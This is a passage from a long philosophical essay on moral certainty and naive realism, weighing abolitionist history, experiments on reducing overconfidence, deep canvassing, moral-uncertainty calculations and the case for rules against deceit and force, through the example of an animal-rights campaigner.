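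This is a strong objection. A critic of certainty has to explain what else would have kept the abolitionists' campaign going for fifty years, and saying that they should have been nicer doesn't explain that.

### The certain people who were wrong

Slavery's defenders were also certain, so certainty can't be what made the abolitionists right. Calhoun told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good". Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has studied how people came to reject slavery, says in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) that slaveholders filled volumes with claims that their slaves were contented and better treated than factory workers in the North. Many of them sincerely thought they were doing the right thing. Their certainty helped keep slavery going, and the abolitionists' certainty may also have helped end it.

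We are also more likely to remember people who were certain of a moral view if they were right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 reformers were certain of an unpopular cause and 100 of them were right. If we remember 50 of those who were right and 5 of the 900 who were wrong, then 10 in 11 of the reformers we remember were right, but only 1 in 10 of all 1,000 were. Someone who judged certainty by the remembered reformers alone would trust it far too much.

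Some of the forgotten reformers did great harm. American eugenicists in the early twentieth century thought of themselves as reformers and were confident that science and decency were on their side. They won laws under which states sterilised more than 60,000 people. If we advise reformers never to doubt themselves, because Garrison didn't, we give future eugenicists the same advice.

### What the runaways showed

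Anderson (2015) also disputes the picture of abolition as the triumph of people who saw the truth and refused to give it up. She argues that abolitionists' moral arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome the biases of those who defended slavery. Like Hare's Nazi, a slaveholder could accept the rule and still defend his conduct, by saying that if he belonged to an inferior race he would want a kind master.

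Anderson thinks that action did what argument alone could not. In the interview, she points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers didn't go south and ask to be enslaved, which is powerful evidence against the claim that slaves were better off than free workers. People in slavery also broke tools, left plantations without a pass and wrote accounts of what had happened to them. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. Anderson uses the word "contention" for such activity, in which people show that they won't accept a rule and make it hard for others to go on as usual. She thinks contention is a way to find out what is right as well as to win, because powerful people otherwise assume that everyone accepts the arrangements that suit them.

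Even the abolitionists had such biases. Condorcet demanded immediate equal rights for women but was prepared to let black slaves wait for theirs. Anderson concludes that Condorcet had the right idea but applied it with a bias he didn't notice.

When slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour would mean, and being certain that slavery was wrong didn't settle this. Many freed people wanted their own land and control over their families' work, not just wages on the old plantations. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) treats these societies as experiments in living, in which people test a moral principle by seeing what it is like to live under it. She argues that in each case the freed people's part in the dispute produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. Although those abolitionists were right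 to condemn slavery, they still had much to learn about freedom from the people who had been enslaved.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by how it came about. If people changed their norms after reducing a bias or learning from experience, we have some reason to think the change is an improvement. Another advantage of her method is that it doesn't assume from the start that we know the right answer, so Judith and Owen could both accept it before knowing which of them it favours.

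Still, Anderson may draw too much from the history of one institution. Determined people could also explain away the evidence of the runaways. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor, claimed that slaves ran away because of a disease he named drapetomania. Nor does mass resistance prove that a rule is unjust, since white Southerners resisted desegregation in large numbers. The slaves' refusal is decisive only if one already thinks their consent matters as much as anyone's, which is close to what the abolitionists had been arguing.

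Her account also fits Judith's cause badly. Pigs can't petition or write testimony, and animal cruelty laws exist because people campaigned on animals' behalf. Owen could say the same about a fetus. When the supposed victims can't speak, much more depends on the judgment of the people who speak for them, and nobody can correct them the way freed slaves corrected the abolitionists.

### How much certainty reform needs

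The history supports part of the objection. Abolition needed people who would carry on when respectable opinion was against them and who wouldn't bargain over whether human beings could be property. Some of them may have needed certainty on that point to keep going. Advice to compromise on every dispute, or to give up whenever clever people disagree, would probably have kept people in slavery longer.

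But the certainty that helped was about a narrow claim, that slavery was wrong. Brown couldn't infer from that claim whether the raid would work, and Condorcet couldn't infer how long anyone should wait for freedom. Abolitionists also didn't need to think their opponents were beyond persuasion. Garrison thought slaveholders were guilty of a great wrong, but he believed he could reach their consciences, and he persisted for more than thirty years.

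It is harder to say whether the reformers needed to be certain even of the narrow claim that slavery was monstrous. People start businesses, marry and undergo surgery without being certain they are right to, and someone who thought slavery very probably monstrous had ample reason to oppose it. It is less clear that such a person would have come back for the next meeting after a mob threw him downstairs. Thousands of people signed petitions and gave up sugar, but we don't know how certain they were because nobody asked them.

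## What makes people less naive about their moral views, and at what cost

Judith could keep campaigning against farming even if she stopped believing that she had simply seen the truth about it. Psychologists have tried several ways of weakening such beliefs, mostly in experiments that take less than an hour. Other researchers have failed to replicate a few of the best-known results.

### Telling people about naive realism

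The most direct method is to describe naive realism and hope that people recognise it in themselves. Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts*, tried this in two experiments with Jewish Israelis and one with Palestinian citizens of Israel. Some participants read a neutral text, while others read a description of naive realism, illustrated with quarrels between married couples or the conflict between Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland. The description left out the participants' own conflict. The researchers then asked participants how open they were to the other side's account of that conflict.

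Hawkish participants on both sides said they were more open after reading about naive realism, but dovish ones didn't change. In the third experiment, hawks were also better than doves at identifying the bias in themselves after reading about it. Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin suggest in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* that this is why the text worked on hawks. This is encouraging, because the hawks had held most firmly to their own side's story, and because people usually see bias in others but not in themselves. But the doves were more open to begin with, so they may have had less room to become more open. The text also warns that people who see only one side miss chances for progress, and few who had just read that would want to tell a researcher that they weren't interested in the other side.

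López-Rodríguez et al. (2021) tried a shorter version in Almería, a Spanish province where about a fifth of residents are foreign nationals. They removed everything about conflict and kept only the description of the bias. In their first experiment, with 237 people, those who read it were more accepting of Moroccan immigrants' cultural differences than those who read nothing. A second experiment suggested that the text worked by making people more open to new information, especially those who were more prejudiced. A third suggested that it also made readers think less highly of themselves.

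These experiments weren't preregistered, meaning the researchers hadn't publicly committed to an analysis beforehand. In the first one, they also dropped 14 people who had read the text too quickly or written nonsense about it. Apparently only people who were given a text could fail these checks, so the researchers removed careless people from that group but not from the comparison group. Eran Halperin worked on both the Israeli and the Spanish studies, so the second set isn't a fully independent confirmation of the first.

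### Explaining policies and training confidence

Another idea is to show people how little they understand. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and three colleagues reported that people became more moderate about a policy after trying to explain, step by step, how it would work. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes preregistered attempts to repeat this with 306, 405 and 343 participants. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Even if the method worked, it might not have much effect on Judith, because she can already explain better than most people how a pig farm works.

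Attempts to train metacognition have had a similar history. In 2019 Jason Carpenter and colleagues reported that people became better at judging their own accuracy on a visual task after several sessions in which they earned more when their confidence matched their performance. The benefit carried over to a memory task. Three years later, Martin Rouy and colleagues pointed out that the first session had offered no such reward, and that the instructions about the confidence scale didn't match the way people earned money. They corrected both problems and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

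Training of this kind also needs agreed correct answers to check against, which ethics lacks. Judith could practise on the factual claims behind her campaign. Before each welfare inspection, she could write down the probability that the farm will fail, and later compare her estimates with the results. In a forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock helped to run, a tutorial of about an hour made people roughly 10 per cent more accurate about political events over the following year. Such practice might help Judith choose tactics, but one can only hope that it would also make her less sure of her moral views.

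### Treating moral beliefs as tools

Moral pragmatists regard moral beliefs as tools that people developed to solve problems and can change when the problems change. *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver* reports four online experiments in China on whether thinking this way makes people more tolerant. In the first, some of the 200 participants read a bare statement that monogamy is the only acceptable form of marriage. Others read about a country that lost many of its men in a war and legalised polygamy in response. On a scale of 1 to 7 for how universal the view was, participants who agreed with the statement rated it 5.20, while those who agreed with the policy rated it 3.57.

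The researchers conclude that people are less absolutist when they face a concrete problem. But the third experiment points to a simpler explanation, which is that hardly anyone would expect an emergency measure to suit every country. That experiment added a version of the story in which the country kept monogamy despite the war. People who agreed with that decision thought it just as universal as the bare statement, although they had read about the same concrete problem.

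The second experiment measured anger at a person who disagreed. Of the 100 people who read the story about the war, 35 accepted polygamy as the solution, and they were much less outraged by dissenters than people who had agreed with the bare statement (3.6 against 5.4). The other 65 rejected it and were almost as outraged as those who had agreed with the bare statement, at 5.0. The average for all 100 readers was about 4.5, so the story may have reduced outrage somewhat, but by much less than the gap between 5.4 and 3.6.

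Pragmatists also face a philosophical difficulty, because to say whether a moral belief works they have to decide whose problems count, and Judith and the farmer disagree about that. Slavery solved a labour problem for plantation owners, and farming pigs solves several problems for the farmer.

### Talking to an opponent

In deep canvassing, a canvasser at a voter's door asks for the voter's opinion without judging it, and the two exchange stories from their own lives that bear on the issue. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published the first sound test in 2016, after the journal *Science* had retracted an earlier study whose author couldn't produce his data. In Miami, 56 canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes each about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. Three months later, the voters who had talked about transgender people were still less prejudiced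 than the control group. Kalla and Broockman later ran three more field experiments with nearly 7,000 voters and found small effects that lasted at least four months. Canvassers who left out the stories and only gave arguments had no detectable effect.

These results are about the voters, though, and Judith would be the canvasser. Kalla and Broockman have also studied activists who held long conversations of this kind with people on the other side, and found that the activists disliked their opponents less afterwards. This is more relevant to Judith, but she could dislike the farmer less and still not think he might be right.

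Stating the farmer's view might come closer. In 1951 the psychologist Carl Rogers suggested a rule for arguments, that nobody may reply until they have restated the last speaker's view to that speaker's satisfaction. If Judith tells the farmer that he thinks a pig's pain doesn't matter, he will say he doesn't think that, and she will have to try again. He decides when she has succeeded, so it isn't enough for her to feel that she has been fair. Researchers have tested this rule much less than deep canvassing. It is also limited, since a good barrister can state the other side's case perfectly without being moved by it.

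The purpose of a conversation may also affect how objective morality seems to people. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people regarded morality as less objective after a cooperative discussion than after a competitive one. The original researchers thought the cooperative group had been arguing to learn and the competitive group to win. Moss and colleagues object that someone who thinks there is no moral truth has less reason to try to learn it from an opponent. Judith can learn about ethics from the farmer only if she thinks there is something to find out and that he may have found some of it.

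### Making room for dissent in a group

One remedy Janis proposed for groupthink was to have a member argue against the group's plan as a devil's advocate. This seems to help. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. But in a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups thought of more and better solutions when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced someone playing the part. The group knows that a devil's advocate will vote with them in the end, so they don't have to wonder whether a sensible colleague has seen something they missed.

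Real dissenters need protection, and even one can change how others behave. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants often went along with a unanimous group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the group only about a quarter as often. Judith's campaign could sensibly let members object anonymously, or promise that nobody will lose a job or a place in the house for objecting. But people have far more to lose by disagreeing with friends about a cause than by disagreeing about the length of a line.

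In *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, Popper says that people find errors by criticising other people's theories and, if they can train themselves to, their own. He thinks self-criticism is highly desirable but not indispensable, because others may criticise us when we fail to. A group of naive realists could therefore still find its mistakes if it listened to someone who didn't share them. In politics, Popper likewise wants to replace the question of who should rule with the question of how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. For Judith's campaign, this approach would mean showing its plans, before acting, to outsiders whose income doesn't depend on the campaign. The CIA's inspector general reviewed the Bay of Pigs plan only after it had failed. There is little experimental evidence on whether such reviews make a moral movement less sure of its views.

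Easy exit matters most in groups like Helen's. A member who has kept her own savings and some friends outside the group can leave when she stops believing. Researchers can't randomly assign people to cults that are easy or hard to leave, so the case for this rests on common sense and former members' reports. But easy exit can also make the remaining group more extreme, because the doubters leave first. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that an organisation may get worse when the people most likely to complain can leave instead. Judith's campaign could reduce the problem by asking people why they left and reading their answers to everyone who stayed.

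### Leaving a gap between belief and action

All these methods may fail to make Judith less sure, but she can still get some protection by not acting on everything she believes. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty suggest that she divide her credence among several moral views, rate how good or bad each option is under each view, and choose the option with the best average rating, weighted by credence. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*.

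Suppose Judith is choosing between burning the farmer's empty barn, publishing an honest film of his farm, and doing nothing. To keep the calculation short, suppose she knows what each would achieve. The numbers are invented.

| | Farming is wrong and force is justified | Farming is wrong but force isn't justified | Farming is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judith's credence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
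| Burn the barn | +10 | −20 | −40 |
| Publish the film | +6 | +6 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she were certain of the view in the first column, she would burn the barn, because 10 is more than 6. With her actual credences, the values are:

- Burn the barn: (0.6 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) − (0.1 × 40) = −4
- Publish the film: (0.6 × 6) + (0.3 × 6) − (0.1 × 2) = 5.2

So she should publish the film, although she thinks burning the barn is more likely than not to be the best thing to do. If her credences in the other two views stayed in the same proportion to each other, her credence in the first would have to rise to about 0.88 before she should burn the barn. She is already 90 per cent sure that farming is wrong, and most of the doubt that stops her is about whether force is justified.

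Critics object that the table puts all three views on one scale, when it isn't clear that such a scale exists. If one view treats property as sacred and another counts only suffering, there is no obvious basis for saying that a wrong under the first is four times as large as a good under the second.

An extreme view can also determine the result even when it has very low credence. If Judith gives a credence of one in a thousand to a view on which burning the barn is worth 20,000, that view adds about 20 to the value of burning and makes it the best option. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested instead imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain over what to do. This should stop a view with very low credence from determining the result, though someone still has to choose the parliament's rules.

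Other philosophers, among them Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the whole approach. They think that what a person ought to do depends on what is right, not on how likely she thinks each moral view is to be right. A slaveholder who carefully weighed his moral uncertainty and kept his slaves would still have done wrong. This is true, but someone who doesn't know which view is right still has to choose somehow.

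The biggest problem for a naive realist is more basic. If Judith is certain of the view in the first column, she will enter a credence of 1, and the method's answer will be to burn the barn.

### Why rules help someone who is too sure

People who drive to a party sometimes hand over their car keys before they start drinking, because they know that alcohol will make them worse both at driving and at judging whether they can drive. A rule against deceit and force can protect Judith in the same way. If her certainty is the problem, she can't use it to judge when an exception is safe.

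Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 campaigners are each certain that a particular lie or act of arson is justified, and that 80 of them are right. Each justified act does 1 unit of good and each mistake does 10 units of harm. If all of them act, they do 80 units of good and 200 of harm. All 100 feel equally sure, so they can't pick out the 20 who are wrong, and they would do better to follow a rule that stops everyone, even though it would also prevent the 80 units of good. If at least 91 of the 100 were right, the rule would prevent more good than harm.

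Deceit and force deserve stricter rules than other tactics because they make mistakes harder to discover. If Judith fakes the film, the public can't learn from it that the farm is better than she thinks. If she frightens the vet into silence, she loses a critic who might have been right. An honest film leaves the farmer free to answer it, and she may learn something from his answer.

No such rule can be absolute. People who hid runaway slaves were right to lie to the men hunting them. But once the rule has exceptions, Judith will probably think she has found one. She could agree on the exceptions in advance with people outside the campaign, and let them decide whether a case qualifies. They could be wrong too, but they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time as she does.

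### Whether doubting moral truth makes people behave worse

Some psychologists worry that people who lose their belief in objective morality will also lose a reason to behave well. In 2013 Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported that people who read an argument for moral relativism were more likely to cheat in a lottery than people who read one for absolutism. In a second study, those who had read relativist material were more willing to say they would steal.

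For *Moral realism as moral motivation*, Young and Durwin (2012) had a canvasser ask 138 passers-by near underground stations in and around Boston to give to a charity for poor children. He first asked some whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong", wherever one comes from. He first asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that there are no absolute right answers. All but one agreed with the view they were asked about. People asked the realist question were about twice as likely to donate as people asked the other question or neither.

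The relativist question didn't reduce giving. People who heard it gave about as often as people who heard neither question. It also didn't reduce giving in a second experiment, in which 191 people said online how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after a relativist one and $6.17 after a question about something else. Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?*, an opinion piece by a researcher in the field, reports that people exposed to relativist ideas gave less often than people exposed to objectivist ones. That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that relativism made people less generous.

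The two experiments also support each other less than they seem to, because the realist question raised giving in different ways. On the street, it increased the number of donors. Online, fewer people offered anything after reading it (80 per cent, against 90 per cent in each of the other groups), but the average rose because more of them offered the full $20. The street canvasser was one of the two researchers and knew the expected result, although Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know.

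No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment. Pölzler and Wright say that the link between objectivism and intolerance has held up well, but that it is "less clear" whether studies that try to change people's views about objectivity can be replicated. A famous result of a similar kind failed to replicate. In a 2008 study, people reminded of moral rules claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than others when they could cheat. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combined 25 attempts to repeat this, with 5,786 participants. In its main analysis, people given the moral reminder claimed 0.11 more puzzles than others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The report didn't test realism, but its result is a reason to be wary when a single question or reading task appears to make people much more honest or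 generous.

The pragmatism researchers tried to increase tolerance without increasing dishonesty. In their fourth experiment, 150 people read about marriage customs from a relativist, pragmatist or absolutist point of view. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, whether they would accept a roommate who thought polygamy was sometimes acceptable and whether they would take advantage of a wrongly priced product at an automatic checkout.

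| Text | Would accept the roommate | Would pay the wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| Relativist | 3.96 | 3.38 |
| Pragmatist | 3.10 | 2.48 |
| Absolutist | 2.16 | 2.54 |

Readers of the pragmatist text showed about half of the extra tolerance and none of the extra dishonesty. The gap between the relativist and absolutist groups also supports what Rai and Holyoak found. But every group read a text, so the absolutist text may have made people more honest, rather than the relativist text making them less honest. Participants also had no real chance to cheat. The absolutist text called monogamy the only ethical form of marriage, while the relativist text urged respect for other customs, so people may have applied what they had just read to the roommate.

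Neither these experiments nor the American ones tested the view Judith most needs, that there is a moral truth and she may be wrong about it. If the realist question does make people more generous, Judith could give up naive realism and keep that benefit, since she can still be a moral realist.

Admitting doubt may harm Judith socially. Moss and colleagues found that people judged relativists to be more tolerant and of better character than objectivists, but judged objectivists to be more morally serious. These judgments also varied with whether the person being judged agreed with them. Judith can admit doubt without becoming a relativist, but her friends in the campaign may still take it as a sign that she is no longer committed, while the farmer may begin to like her more.

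### Whether humility favours the status quo

Reformers have a more serious complaint. If Judith and the farmer both become less sure, she may stop trying to change things, since that means persuading a great many people, but he will carry on farming because he doesn't have to persuade anyone. A rule against force also suits him better, since he already owns the pigs and the law lets him farm them.

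Part of this complaint is mistaken, because doubt applies to the farmer's belief as much as to hers. A school cook might think there is only a 0.2 chance that serving pork is seriously wrong. She values serving lentils at 0 and serving pork at 1 if it is permissible, because pork is a little nicer, but at −20 if it is wrong. The expected value of serving pork is then (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 20), or −3.2, so she would switch to lentils without ever becoming convinced that serving pork is wrong. The objections to such sums apply equally whether the answer favours changing the menu or leaving it alone.

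The rest of the complaint is fair. People usually demand more proof of a new moral claim than of one they grew up with, and a call for humility gives them a respectable reason to do so. While they wait for the proof, the pigs or the slaves continue to be harmed. Rules against deceit and force don't prevent that harm, though they leave Judith free to publish, boycott and refuse to take part.

Popper denies that fallibilism leads to relativism or silence. Like Rydenfelt, he thinks that someone who says "I may be wrong" assumes there is something to be right about. He traces this view to the pre-Socratic philosopher Xenophanes and finds in it Voltaire's basis for tolerance, that we all make mistakes and should pardon one another's. The fallibilist still makes claims, but she offers each one as a guess and asks other people to help by "criticizing it as severely as you can". She also doesn't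 have to defer to whoever is in charge. Popper agrees with Kant that a person who receives a command must judge for herself whether it would be moral to obey.

Judith can therefore tell the parish meeting that farming pigs is wrong, give her reasons and ask the farmer to find flaws in them. But Popper's method doesn't help her much if the farmer doesn't want to answer.
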